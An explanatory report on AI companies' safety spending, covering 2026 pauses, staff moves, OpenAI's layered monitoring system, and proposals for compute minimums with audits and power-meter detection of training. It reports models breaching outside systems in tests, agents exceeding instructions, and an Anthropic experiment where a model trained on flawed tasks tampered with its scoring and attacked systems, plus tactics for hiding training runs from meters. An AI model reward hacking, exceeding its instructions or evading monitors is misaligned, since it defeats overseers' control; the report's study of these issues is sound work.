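The second demand is stricter because it asks companies to bind themselves to a minimum and to spend the money on "AI safety", with no mention of ethical use. The same four people were behind both texts, so the statement adds little independent support for the figure of a third.

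### Why a third

Bengio and colleagues argue for spending much more on safety because training bigger models with more compute can make them more capable but can't solve the main safety problems. These problems are also unlikely to disappear as models improve, and few people had worked on many of them. Bengio and colleagues think society should prepare early because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon.

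These are good reasons for a large increase, but they would support a quarter or a half about as well as a third. The only argument for the size of the share is an aside that a third is "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If a company divides $300 million equally between safety, capability research and product development, safety gets as much as capability research. If the budget covers only safety and capability research, safety gets $100 million and capability research gets $200 million, which are only loosely comparable.

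The authors also admit they don't know whether technical work can solve the problems in time. Some problems may need a conceptual breakthrough, and a company that multiplied its safety budget by five in one year might struggle to find enough good projects.

No frontier company seems to have published a detailed reply. The closest commitment is OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, which came three months before the paper and covered a smaller share of a narrower set of resources. A September 2026 statement from Anthropic could be read as a partial answer. When it published its compute figures, the company cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training very large models, Infobae reported. Anthropic also mentioned reserving resources for safety as one possible use of such figures, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*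 (2026), but it did not propose a level for itself.

### Estimates of current practice

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published the most recent staff count, which she called a rough estimate, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of the 373 worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

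Mentat objects that the count has no definition of safety. Outsiders usually have to work from job titles, team pages and published research, so they can easily miss an engineer who spends two days a week on safeguards. The total is also a poor match for the one-third demand because it includes salespeople and lawyers, whose pay does not come out of a research budget. If only half of the 11,000 did research and engineering, the 373 would be 6.8 percent of that half, and a third of it would be about 1,800 people.

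The best compute figure is still the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic used for safety in its July week. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so counting some of that work as safety would have produced a higher figure. A single large training run could also change the share a great deal from one week to the next.

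News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had measured. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, described the 6 to 12 percent as compute for "safety monitoring", which normally means watching models at work rather than studying how to align them. EconoTimes took the 12 percent to be the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research. Soni and Infobae reported it as the share of compute for AI-driven research that went to safety, which is probably right. With definitions this unclear, a company could probably meet a one-third minimum on paper by choosing a convenient one.

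Publications are easier for outsiders to count. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, and is several years old. Counting a single company's papers would be less useful, because a company has commercial reasons to keep its best capability research secret and good reasons to publish its safety research. Safety could make up half of its papers but only 5 percent of its budget. A count of titles also gives a short blog post the same weight as a project that used thousands of chips.

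Surveys, such as the questionnaire behind the Future of Life Institute's index, could in principle supply the missing figures, but each company would use its own definition of who works on safety. The one-third demand is about spending, and nobody outside the companies has a good figure for that. A research budget pays for both staff and compute, so a company with 3.4 percent of its research staff and 6 percent of its research compute on safety would be spending between 3.4 and 6 percent of its research budget on safety. It would need to spend five to ten times as much to reach a third.

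### What happens when the definition changes

That multiple depends heavily on what the company counts. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, has a research and development budget of $1 billion. The first row below uses Anthropic's 6 percent, and the other amounts are made up.

| Work | Cost | Safety share if Larkfield counts this row and all rows above it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and tests for dangerous abilities | $60 million | 6 percent |
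| Work that advances safety and capability equally | $50 million | 11 percent |
| Developing filters against misuse | $30 million | 14 percent |
| Product safety, such as reducing bias and harmful advice | $80 million | 22 percent |
| Security for model weights and research systems | $60 million | 28 percent |

Larkfield can therefore report anything from 6 to 28 percent without reassigning any researchers. The largest increase comes from counting product safety, much of which the company would pay for anyway to keep its customers.

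The two versions of the demand also give different results. The list of research problems in *Managing extreme AI risks* clearly includes the first row and seems to include misuse filters and the work on bias. It leaves out security for model weights, which the paper presents as a measure that governments should require. The three included rows come to $170 million, or 17 percent, so Larkfield is about halfway to a third. Under the Dialogue's narrower phrase, "AI safety", Larkfield might count only the first row and the filters, which would put it at 9 percent, about a quarter of the way to a third.

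Running the filters is a separate cost from developing them. Suppose Larkfield checks every customer's request for signs of misuse, which takes $50 million of compute a year from the budget for serving customers. Adding that sum to the first row, while still dividing by the research budget, would raise the share from 6 to 11 percent, and the share would keep rising as Larkfield found more customers. The sample records in Dean and Larsen's proposal label research, monitoring and serving customers separately, which would make this kind of error easier to spot.

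Westover and Sheffield point out that a limit on capability research could simply count everything an AI company does as capability research. They prefer a more detailed definition because it leaves companies free to use compute for safety. If that definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider removing its exemption for narrow safety work. A one-third minimum for safety spending has no such fallback, because applying it requires a definition of safety.

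### Jones's calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to work out how much to spend on safety based on the size of the danger. He considers two ways AI could kill everyone (Gilson, 2026). Someone could use it to make a weapon such as an engineered virus, or a superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, perhaps without malice. Jones said the question at first seemed to him too open-ended for standard economics, according to DT Next.

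Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life when deciding, for example, whether a safer road is worth its cost. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing each person, avoiding that risk is worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person, or roughly 5 percent of GDP a year if spread over two decades.

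Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. By the $10 million rule, avoiding that risk entirely would have been worth $30,000 per person, far more than the 4 percent of GDP, which was less than $4,000 per person. The country has therefore already accepted a large economic cost to address a smaller risk.

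The figure of 5 percent of GDP applies only if the spending removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, the same reasoning would justify about 0.5 percent. Jones therefore builds a model in which the effectiveness of the spending can vary. He reports in the abstract that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on future generations.

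The best amount to spend in the model varies widely with its assumptions. It is 8.3 percent of GDP a year if the risk is half as large as in the main case, and 5.9 percent if spending can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half. It rises to 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. The weakest assumption is probably the one about effectiveness, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of alignment research reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Jones told Gilson that he could not say exactly what the right number is.

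His method is still better than picking a fraction, because a critic can change one assumption and see how the result changes. For instance, someone who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent can divide the rough 5 percent figure by ten.

However, Jones's result is a share of national income, so a company can't use it to decide how to divide its research budget. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. At its early 2026 rate, a third of Anthropic's spending on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude would be about $4 billion a year. If Jones is even roughly right, society should spend far more than a few companies would under the one-third rule, and governments would probably have to pay for most of it. Some of the cost might not be research spending. The 4 percent of GDP in the Covid comparison was lost economic activity, and the equivalent for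 AI could include the income that companies and customers give up when development slows.

### What a third might buy

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice inside a single company that starts with 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and 45 percent on serving customers. Safety therefore starts with about 9 percent of the research compute, somewhat more than Anthropic reported for July.

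Gan assumes that half of what the company learns about safety at the start needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying the models the company already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the compute for safety research, so quadrupling that compute doubles it. If the company kept its total research compute the same and gave safety a third of it, safety research would have 3.7 times as much compute as before. On Gan's assumptions, the company would then learn about safety about 46 percent faster, a substantial gain but much smaller than the increase in compute.

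The model can also be used to calculate a share for safety. Gan assumes that the extra safety compute is taken from compute that would otherwise serve customers, who may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of their services while the company develops its most advanced model. Under these assumptions, the largest constant share for safety is about 15 percent of all compute, or 23 percent of research compute. This is closer to a third than anything the companies have reported, but it depends on the limit Gan chose. With half the permitted loss, the same formula gives about 17 percent of research compute. For the share to reach a third, customers would have to lose about a quarter of the value of their services over that period.

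## The compute and staff that OpenAI and Anthropic moved in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic moved staff to safety and security work in 2026, and OpenAI moved compute as well. Both also paused or delayed some training. Neither appears to have promised to keep a fixed share of its staff or compute on safety.

Most of the changes came after July, when both companies disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic had already begun moving engineers to security in April.

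The pauses affected two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it attempts tasks and learns from the score each attempt receives.

The table lists the main figures. Both companies now let outside evaluators work inside them, so some rows name a possible checker.

| Move | What it is a share of | How long it lasts | What it is for | Who outside could check |
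|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: pause in some reinforcement learning, August | No share given | Two weeks | Time to strengthen research systems and monitoring | Nobody at the time |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, August | One run of unknown size | No end date given | Time to test safeguards on smaller runs | Nobody at the time |
| OpenAI: about 20 percent for monitoring | The inference compute being monitored | As long as the monitoring runs | Monitoring | OpenAI's embedded assessors, if their scope covers it |
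| OpenAI: a quarter of production engineers | Production engineers only | No known minimum or end date | Security | The same assessors, with the same limit |
| OpenAI: 5 to 10 percent of compute | Compute, but the exact total is unclear | No known minimum or end date | Safety, with no clear split between research and monitoring | The same assessors, with the same limit |
| Anthropic: about 150 product engineers, from April | No share given | Temporary | Security, reliability and privacy | Nobody at the time |
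| Anthropic: dozens of technical staff, then more than 100 others | No share given | No known minimum or end date | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | METR, if its access covers staffing |
| Anthropic: delay to pretraining | No share given | At least six weeks | Time for safety and security work | METR |
| Anthropic: wait before new models help build others | No share given | 14 days for each new model | A limit on AI-driven capability research | METR |

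### OpenAI's pauses

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and tests continued. Some training and testing of Astra, the model that OpenAI suspected of having critical hacking abilities, carried on under the new security rules, although *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (Ruwitch, 2026) described the change as a two-week pause on developing Astra.

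Pausing a model's training doesn't by itself move any compute to safety research. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, for example, most of the compute that Astra-class models stopped using went to other models. According to OpenAI's figures, total compute for the workloads it analysed fell by only about 2 percent.

*An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry slowdown on the day the company published those figures. OpenAI keeping its chips in use doesn't contradict his argument, but pausing one model slows the company much less than the headline suggests.

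In August, many OpenAI workloads could restart only after engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and the company put safety and alignment work first in the queue. A permanent rule that safety experiments always go first when chips are scarce could be useful, because the company wouldn't have to calculate a share for safety. It would still have to decide which experiments counted as safety work.

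OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The end of this pause depended on a result instead of a date, which is sensible when nobody knows how long the work will take. But OpenAI did not publicly define the result, and it would judge for itself whether it had achieved it.

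On September 28, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). If it did, the pause is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a promise would be, although the company also had a commercial interest in avoiding another breach.

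### A quarter of the engineers and a slice of the compute

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. That is a smaller share of OpenAI's technical staff and of its staff as a whole, and the number of people moved depends on how many production engineers the company has.

These engineers went to security, where their experience with OpenAI's live systems is probably most useful. Someone who knows how to keep a large service running can help isolate a research cluster from the internet within weeks, but would need much longer to become a good alignment researcher. The move therefore does little for the open-ended research that the Superalignment team was supposed to do.

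The compute figure is closer to a real shift towards safety. Mark Chen, a research executive at OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its compute from training new models to safety. This is the closest OpenAI has come to giving an official figure for safety compute since its 2023 pledge, but Chen was describing a change already made and did not commit the company to continuing it.

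Chen's figure is also a change in OpenAI's safety compute, so readers can't tell from it how much of the company's compute now goes to safety. A company that moves 5 percent of its compute to safety could be going from 1 percent to 6 or from 10 percent to 15. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 6 percent of research compute that Anthropic reported for one week in July.

The amount moved also depends on which total the percentage refers to. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and uses 400 of them to train new models. If it moves 5 to 10 percent of all its compute from training to safety, safety gains 50 to 100 units and training loses up to a quarter of its compute. If it moves 5 to 10 percent of its training compute, safety gains only 20 to 40 units. A short spoken description like Chen's would fit either move.

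### Two different 20 percents

In its August post, OpenAI also estimated that monitoring costs "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Readers could easily confuse this with the 20 percent the company promised in 2023. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* has a headline about companies devoting 20 percent of their resources to alignment, but the article explains that OpenAI was not claiming to give alignment 20 percent of its chips, budget or researchers.

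In 2023, OpenAI promised to give a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, whereas the 2026 figure is an estimate of the resources needed to monitor a model while it works.

Inference compute is used in training and testing as well as for customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task before it learns from the score, and in testing, it answers questions. OpenAI now requires monitoring in both settings when the models can use tools, such as software that runs code, and are at least as capable as its Sol model. Since August 7, it has also monitored every other use of Astra with tools.

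The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). Anything suspicious goes to AI investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system calls in safety, security and research staff, who have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI says they are "expected to pause the activity" themselves, although Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic. Monitoring therefore also takes staff time, which the 20 percent does not include.

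The two figures also change differently as a company grows. Suppose the company with 1,000 units of compute monitors 300 units of inference, and monitoring uses another 60 units, or 6 percent of its total compute. If the company doubles the inference it monitors, monitoring uses 120 units, even if the company does no more alignment research. If it then finds a way to monitor just as well with half the compute, monitoring falls back to 60 units. A fall in monitoring overhead could therefore be a good sign, while a fall in compute for alignment research would usually be a bad one.

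Six percent is also within Chen's range of 5 to 10 percent, so the new monitoring system could account for most or all of the compute that OpenAI moved if he was counting monitoring as safety. If he was counting only research, the company made a much bigger change.

OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the compute overhead of its safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). The company therefore has to accept lower margins or give up other work. The cost has probably grown since August. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses with tools.

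It would be hard to argue that monitoring current models counts toward the 2023 pledge as originally worded, because that pledge was for research on superintelligence alignment. Monitoring might well count under the wording that OpenAI gave senators in 2024, which covered AI safety across the company.

### Anthropic's engineers in the spring

Anthropic made its first large move in response to its own growth. By early April, its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was increasing faster than its defences. Its Mythos model was an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, and staff were using so many AI agents that older methods of controlling access no longer worked well.

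Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, reports that the company responded by redirecting roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

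The 150 is a count of people, given without a total, and it covers reliability work as well as security. None of this work was alignment research, and part of it would have made sense for a company with no interest in AI safety, because reliability work keeps a service running for customers.

Anthropic designed the move to be temporary. Each team could return to its old work only after meeting strict exit criteria, and most had done so by early summer. This approach works well for a security project, because engineers stay only until they have finished, but it would work badly for alignment, because nobody could write a criterion for when that research is done.

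Most of the teams had therefore met their criteria by the time the public learned of the 150 people. Anthropic had probably returned most of those people to product work months before September, so a reader who saw the figure that month could easily have thought, wrongly, that the company still had 150 more people on security than usual.

Anthropic also put engineers' time into safety in April, when it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks on which its models train) for about a month. Some tasks rewarded models for cheating, and the company was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, the people who had built the tasks tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing the problems.

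To find out what flawed training environments can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that previous models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the model attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring to succeed at its tasks. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The 80 environments were far worse than a normal mix, so the experiment exaggerates the danger of a few flawed ones. It is still decent evidence that routine quality control can make models safer. A count limited to safety researchers would leave out most of the people who do that work.

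After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused training in its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal hacking tests. Most of the training had resumed by August 31. In mid-August, Constantin reported that the company saw no need to slow down, but by September its chief executive was calling for the whole industry to slow down.

### The moves Amodei announced in November

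In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that AI had become good enough at building its successors to advance faster than the people trying to control it. He wanted companies to slow down and use the time for safety. He thought an extra year or two would be valuable now because current models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them about what goes wrong.

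He also wrote, without giving a number, that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. The company's estimate for July was 6 percent of research compute, but his phrase also covers policy work and public information, which use very little compute.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), came out on November 30 and described more specific actions. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur).

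The 150 engineers moved in April came from products, so their move mostly held back new features. Moving people from pretraining and reinforcement learning, by contrast, takes skills away from capability research and brings them to safety. These people also know how the models are made, and some of them could probably do useful alignment research fairly soon.

Olson's earlier count put full-time safety staff at Google DeepMind and Anthropic together at only about 170, so adding well over 100 people at Anthropic alone could be a very large increase. But many of them may be working on security or monitoring, which her count may not have fully included. Without a breakdown, anywhere from a handful to most of them could have moved to alignment research.

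Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay could halve a three-month lead.

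A delay gives safety teams more time before the next model arrives, even if they get no extra people or chips. They may or may not also get the chips intended for the delayed training. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $1.4 billion every six weeks on compute for training, research and its own use of Claude. Pretraining one model takes only part of that, but probably enough to greatly increase a safety team's budget. The company has described how it used the delay for staffing and security, but not how it used the spare compute.

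It did report finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This figure measures work done, so in some ways it is more useful than a count of engineers. It would be more informative with some indication of severity, since one serious issue can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. This is the most rule-like of the November measures. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait over time. If a company produced a new model every 100 days, capability researchers could still use the newest one for 86 of those days under a 14-day wait, compared with 25 under a 75-day wait.

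The rule as reported does not stop safety researchers from using the new model during the wait. If they can use it, they would have better AI labour than their capability colleagues for two weeks, a resource advantage that headcounts would not measure. Its size would depend on how Anthropic distinguishes safety work from capability work, and on whether the safety teams had enough compute to run the model at scale.

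### Whether the moves will last

Amodei called the November actions "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic has described staff moves that it has made and is still making, but it has not yet committed to formalising them. It could send the 100 employees back to pretraining in February without breaking any promise.

Anthropic could formalise the moves by adding to its Responsible Scaling Policy a minimum number of safety staff, or a rule that it will publicly disclose any large reduction. If it put the same minimum in its California framework, the state could enforce it. Anthropic seems to have done neither so far. The five principles in Amodei's outline for legislation cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI and the pace of development. They do not include a minimum budget for safety.

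OpenAI has made some of its changes more permanent. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also introduced safety cases, the structured arguments about risk it had called for in September. These rules don't set an amount the company must spend on safety, but they could force it to spend more, because it earns nothing from a model that fails its review until somebody fixes the problem.

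Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite the commercial sensitivity. Outsiders will be able to follow how fast OpenAI's models improve, but they still have no regular figure for the compute used to keep those models safe.

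Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures for staff or compute moved in 2026, though they may have made similar moves privately. Google and Meta have reported incidents, which KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI with Meta in its headline, but a company that says little about its safety staff could be doing more or less than people assume.

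Supporters of the pauses tend to judge them by how dangerous the models are. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told Ruwitch that people should handle such models like a hazardous substance in a laboratory, and he approved of stopping until safety caught up. Mia Glaese, who oversees model evaluations at OpenAI, called the company's response "an all-hands-on-deck effort". Fortune reported that other safety experts welcomed the pauses and new controls, though some wanted more.

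The blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing, but considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for the risks ahead. On this view, moving 100 people improves a plan that is still too dangerous. He also doubts Amodei's promise to stop if safe development proved impossible, because Amodei has not explained how Anthropic would find that out.

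Investors could push in the other direction. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in an announcement that came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The timing makes the announcement more credible, since a newly listed company has good reason to avoid bad news about its next product. It also makes the arrangement more fragile, because Anthropic will have to explain to shareholders each quarter why some of its best engineers are not building the next model, and it has no published minimum for safety work to point to.

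### What evaluators inside the companies can see

Embedded evaluators are the best prospect for checking these moves. They are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to the idea in September, comparing the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The evaluators' job is to verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes.

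Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have such access. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI agreed to similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An evaluator with the right access could answer most of the open questions about the 2026 figures. Staff records would show how many of the 100 employees went to alignment research and how many were still there six months later. Chip allocation logs would show whether OpenAI's 5 to 10 percent went to experiments or to monitoring. If Anthropic carries out its plan to open its compute figures to evaluators, METR may eventually be able to check the share used for safety directly.

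Some evidence suggests that evaluators can obtain and publish sensitive findings. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, a figure that would interest competitors. But thezvi argues that evaluators have not received the "employee-like" access the companies promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Detailed records of who works on what, and with how many chips, are among the information competitors would most want.

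Evaluators also need a commitment to compare the records with. If Anthropic had promised to keep at least 100 of the transferred employees on safety through 2027, METR could report a breach if the number fell to 80. Without that promise, METR could still publish the drop, but Anthropic could reply that the work was finished, as it was for most of its product teams in the spring.

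## Proposals for a legal minimum share of compute

A law could require companies to devote a fixed share of their compute to safety research, which they have declined to promise. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of advanced AI, proposed such a law in August 2026. It would require frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research.

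The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would not set a share. It would encourage companies to move resources only after AI research passes a risk threshold. The economist Li Gan has modelled whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research.

### Seventy, twenty-five and five

The AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* on August 5, about a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. The Project wrote it in less than a week and calls its proposals tentative.

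It offers four options. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute for external inference. The second is the set of minimum compute shares. The third would limit which models companies may use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth is a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. The group would start with the simple measures and work towards the difficult ones, but it advises against combining the compute shares with the limit on research models.

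The 70 percent minimum for external inference lets a company keep earning money while it does less research. A company could try to get around the minimum by training on its customers' conversations, or by having a customer generate training data with its model and then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree to do neither.

The 25 percent minimum is for safety research, and a company could meet it partly by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The remaining 5 percent has to cover all capability research, including training, experiments and the AI models that act as researchers. The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

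The proposal would be a very large change for a company like Anthropic. The table compares it with Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, using the company's July figure for safety.

| Use of compute | Anthropic, early 2026 | AI Futures Project's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| External inference | Up to 34 percent | At least 70 percent |
| Safety research | About 4 percent | At least 25 percent |
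| Everything else | About 62 percent | At most 5 percent |

"Everything else" includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, some of which is unrelated to research. The proposal sets no separate share for such use, so a company would probably have to fit it into the 5 percent.

A 5 percent limit would loosen over time, however, because it is a share of a growing total. Anthropic's compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year. If that growth continued, 5 percent of next year's spending would be about as much as 19 percent of this year's.

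Members of the AI Futures Project all support trying moderate limits now, including a minimum of 5 to 20 percent for safety. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile, but the group would impose them by the time companies have an "Automated Coder". A company has one when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. The members' median dates for this range from 2027 to 2030.

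### Publication instead of a definition

The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know much more about their own work than regulators do and most research probably advances both.

Suppose researchers build a tool that detects when a coding agent is cheating on its tasks. The company can use it both to stop a misbehaving agent and to remove flawed tasks from its training data, which would make the next model a better programmer. A regulator would have to decide whether the project counts as safety work before anyone knew which use would matter more, and would depend on the company for most of the relevant facts.

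The AI Futures Project's solution is to make companies publish the research they do with their safety compute. A capability experiment that costs $10 million might give a company a $30 million advantage if it kept the result secret. If it had to publish the result and the code, competitors could copy the improvement, and most of the advantage would disappear. The company would then have little reason to disguise the experiment as safety research. An auditor could also check for publication without first deciding what kind of research the work was.

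If companies had to publish everything, they would avoid using their best models and production code in safety experiments, and researchers might end up studying systems that differ from the ones that matter. The AI Futures Project would therefore require companies to publish all results by default, and all code except for exemptions approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further redactions. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that the company published any progress on capabilities.

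Because the group is unsure how well these rules would work, it would start with a minimum of about 5 percent of compute. The government could tolerate that much even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability research. The government would then adjust the publication rules until they seemed to produce safety research without too much capability research, and then raise the minimum to about 25 percent.

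This avoids the need for a definition, but it weakens the incentive to cheat without removing it. A company that runs an experiment learns the result before its competitors do, and a few weeks' head start can be valuable. The exceptions could also make published code hard for others to use. Publication doesn't stop a company from filling its quota with pointless experiments either, although outside researchers could still see them.

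The AI Futures Project considers one alternative about as good as publication. Auditors would verify that a company was using the compute for safety research and estimate how much any discoveries about capabilities could improve its frontier models. The government would adjust the minimum according to that estimate. This would protect the company's secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

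### What auditors and meters could check

The AI Futures Project would give outside or government auditors access similar to a privileged employee's. The auditors would check that compute reported as external inference served outside customers, and that the company was not training on the data this inference produced. The group thinks interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be sufficient if penalties were severe enough.

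Auditors currently have access only with the companies' permission. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company could cooperate while the findings were harmless and restrict access once an audit threatened its training plans. A law could solve this by requiring companies to give auditors access, as banks must give examiners.

Passing such a law could take a long time. The AI Futures Project says the government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, but accepts that some measures may need approval from Congress. One commenter argued that no existing federal statute clearly covers compute allocation, and that a new law and its rules would take four to six years. Another replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. These are informal opinions, but even a two-year delay could extend past the AI Futures Project's earliest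 dates for an Automated Coder.

An auditor with access would also need to account for all of a company's chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre operator adds up its declared and verified uses of compute and compares the sum with its total capacity. If a company has 100 units of compute and can account for 96, it can be hiding at most 4.

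The sums are harder in practice because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In the same work's example, a company declares a training run of 10^25 operations, but its chips performed 1.5 times as many. An auditor who relied on the declared figure would be unable to explain a third of the chips' work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that operators could produce a receipt for each workload without revealing its contents, and show that the receipts add up to the full capacity. Someone would still have to decide which activities belong in each category. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) identifies this as a key challenge for any accounting standard.

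Small errors would matter a lot under a 70/25/5 rule. If the 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen thought achievable is a share of all compute, a company could hide as much capability research as the 5 percent the rule allows.

Some checks don't require trusting the company. A large training run alternates between calculating, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results between chips, which uses less. This cycle repeats about once a second, giving the data centre's power use a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed a method for following that rhythm as it drifts. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs in five-minute observations, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

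The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method. The strongest version hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of observation still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. In small training experiments, this tactic also required 93 to 267 percent more compute to reach the same result. The results are promising, but nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

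A power meter could help enforce the 70 percent minimum by showing that a data centre supposedly serving customers was training a model instead. But it could not show whom a finished model was serving, because AI systems doing research for the company also run on inference, and their power use could look much like that of models serving paying customers. A meter also could not distinguish safety research from capability research, because a training run uses power in the same pattern whatever its purpose. Auditors would still have to look inside the company to tell the two kinds of research apart.

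### What the proposal's own authors doubt

The AI Futures Project thinks a fixed share would slow AI development at the wrong time, because most of the delay would come while models were still relatively weak. The group would prefer to slow down later, when models are more dangerous and can help more with alignment research.

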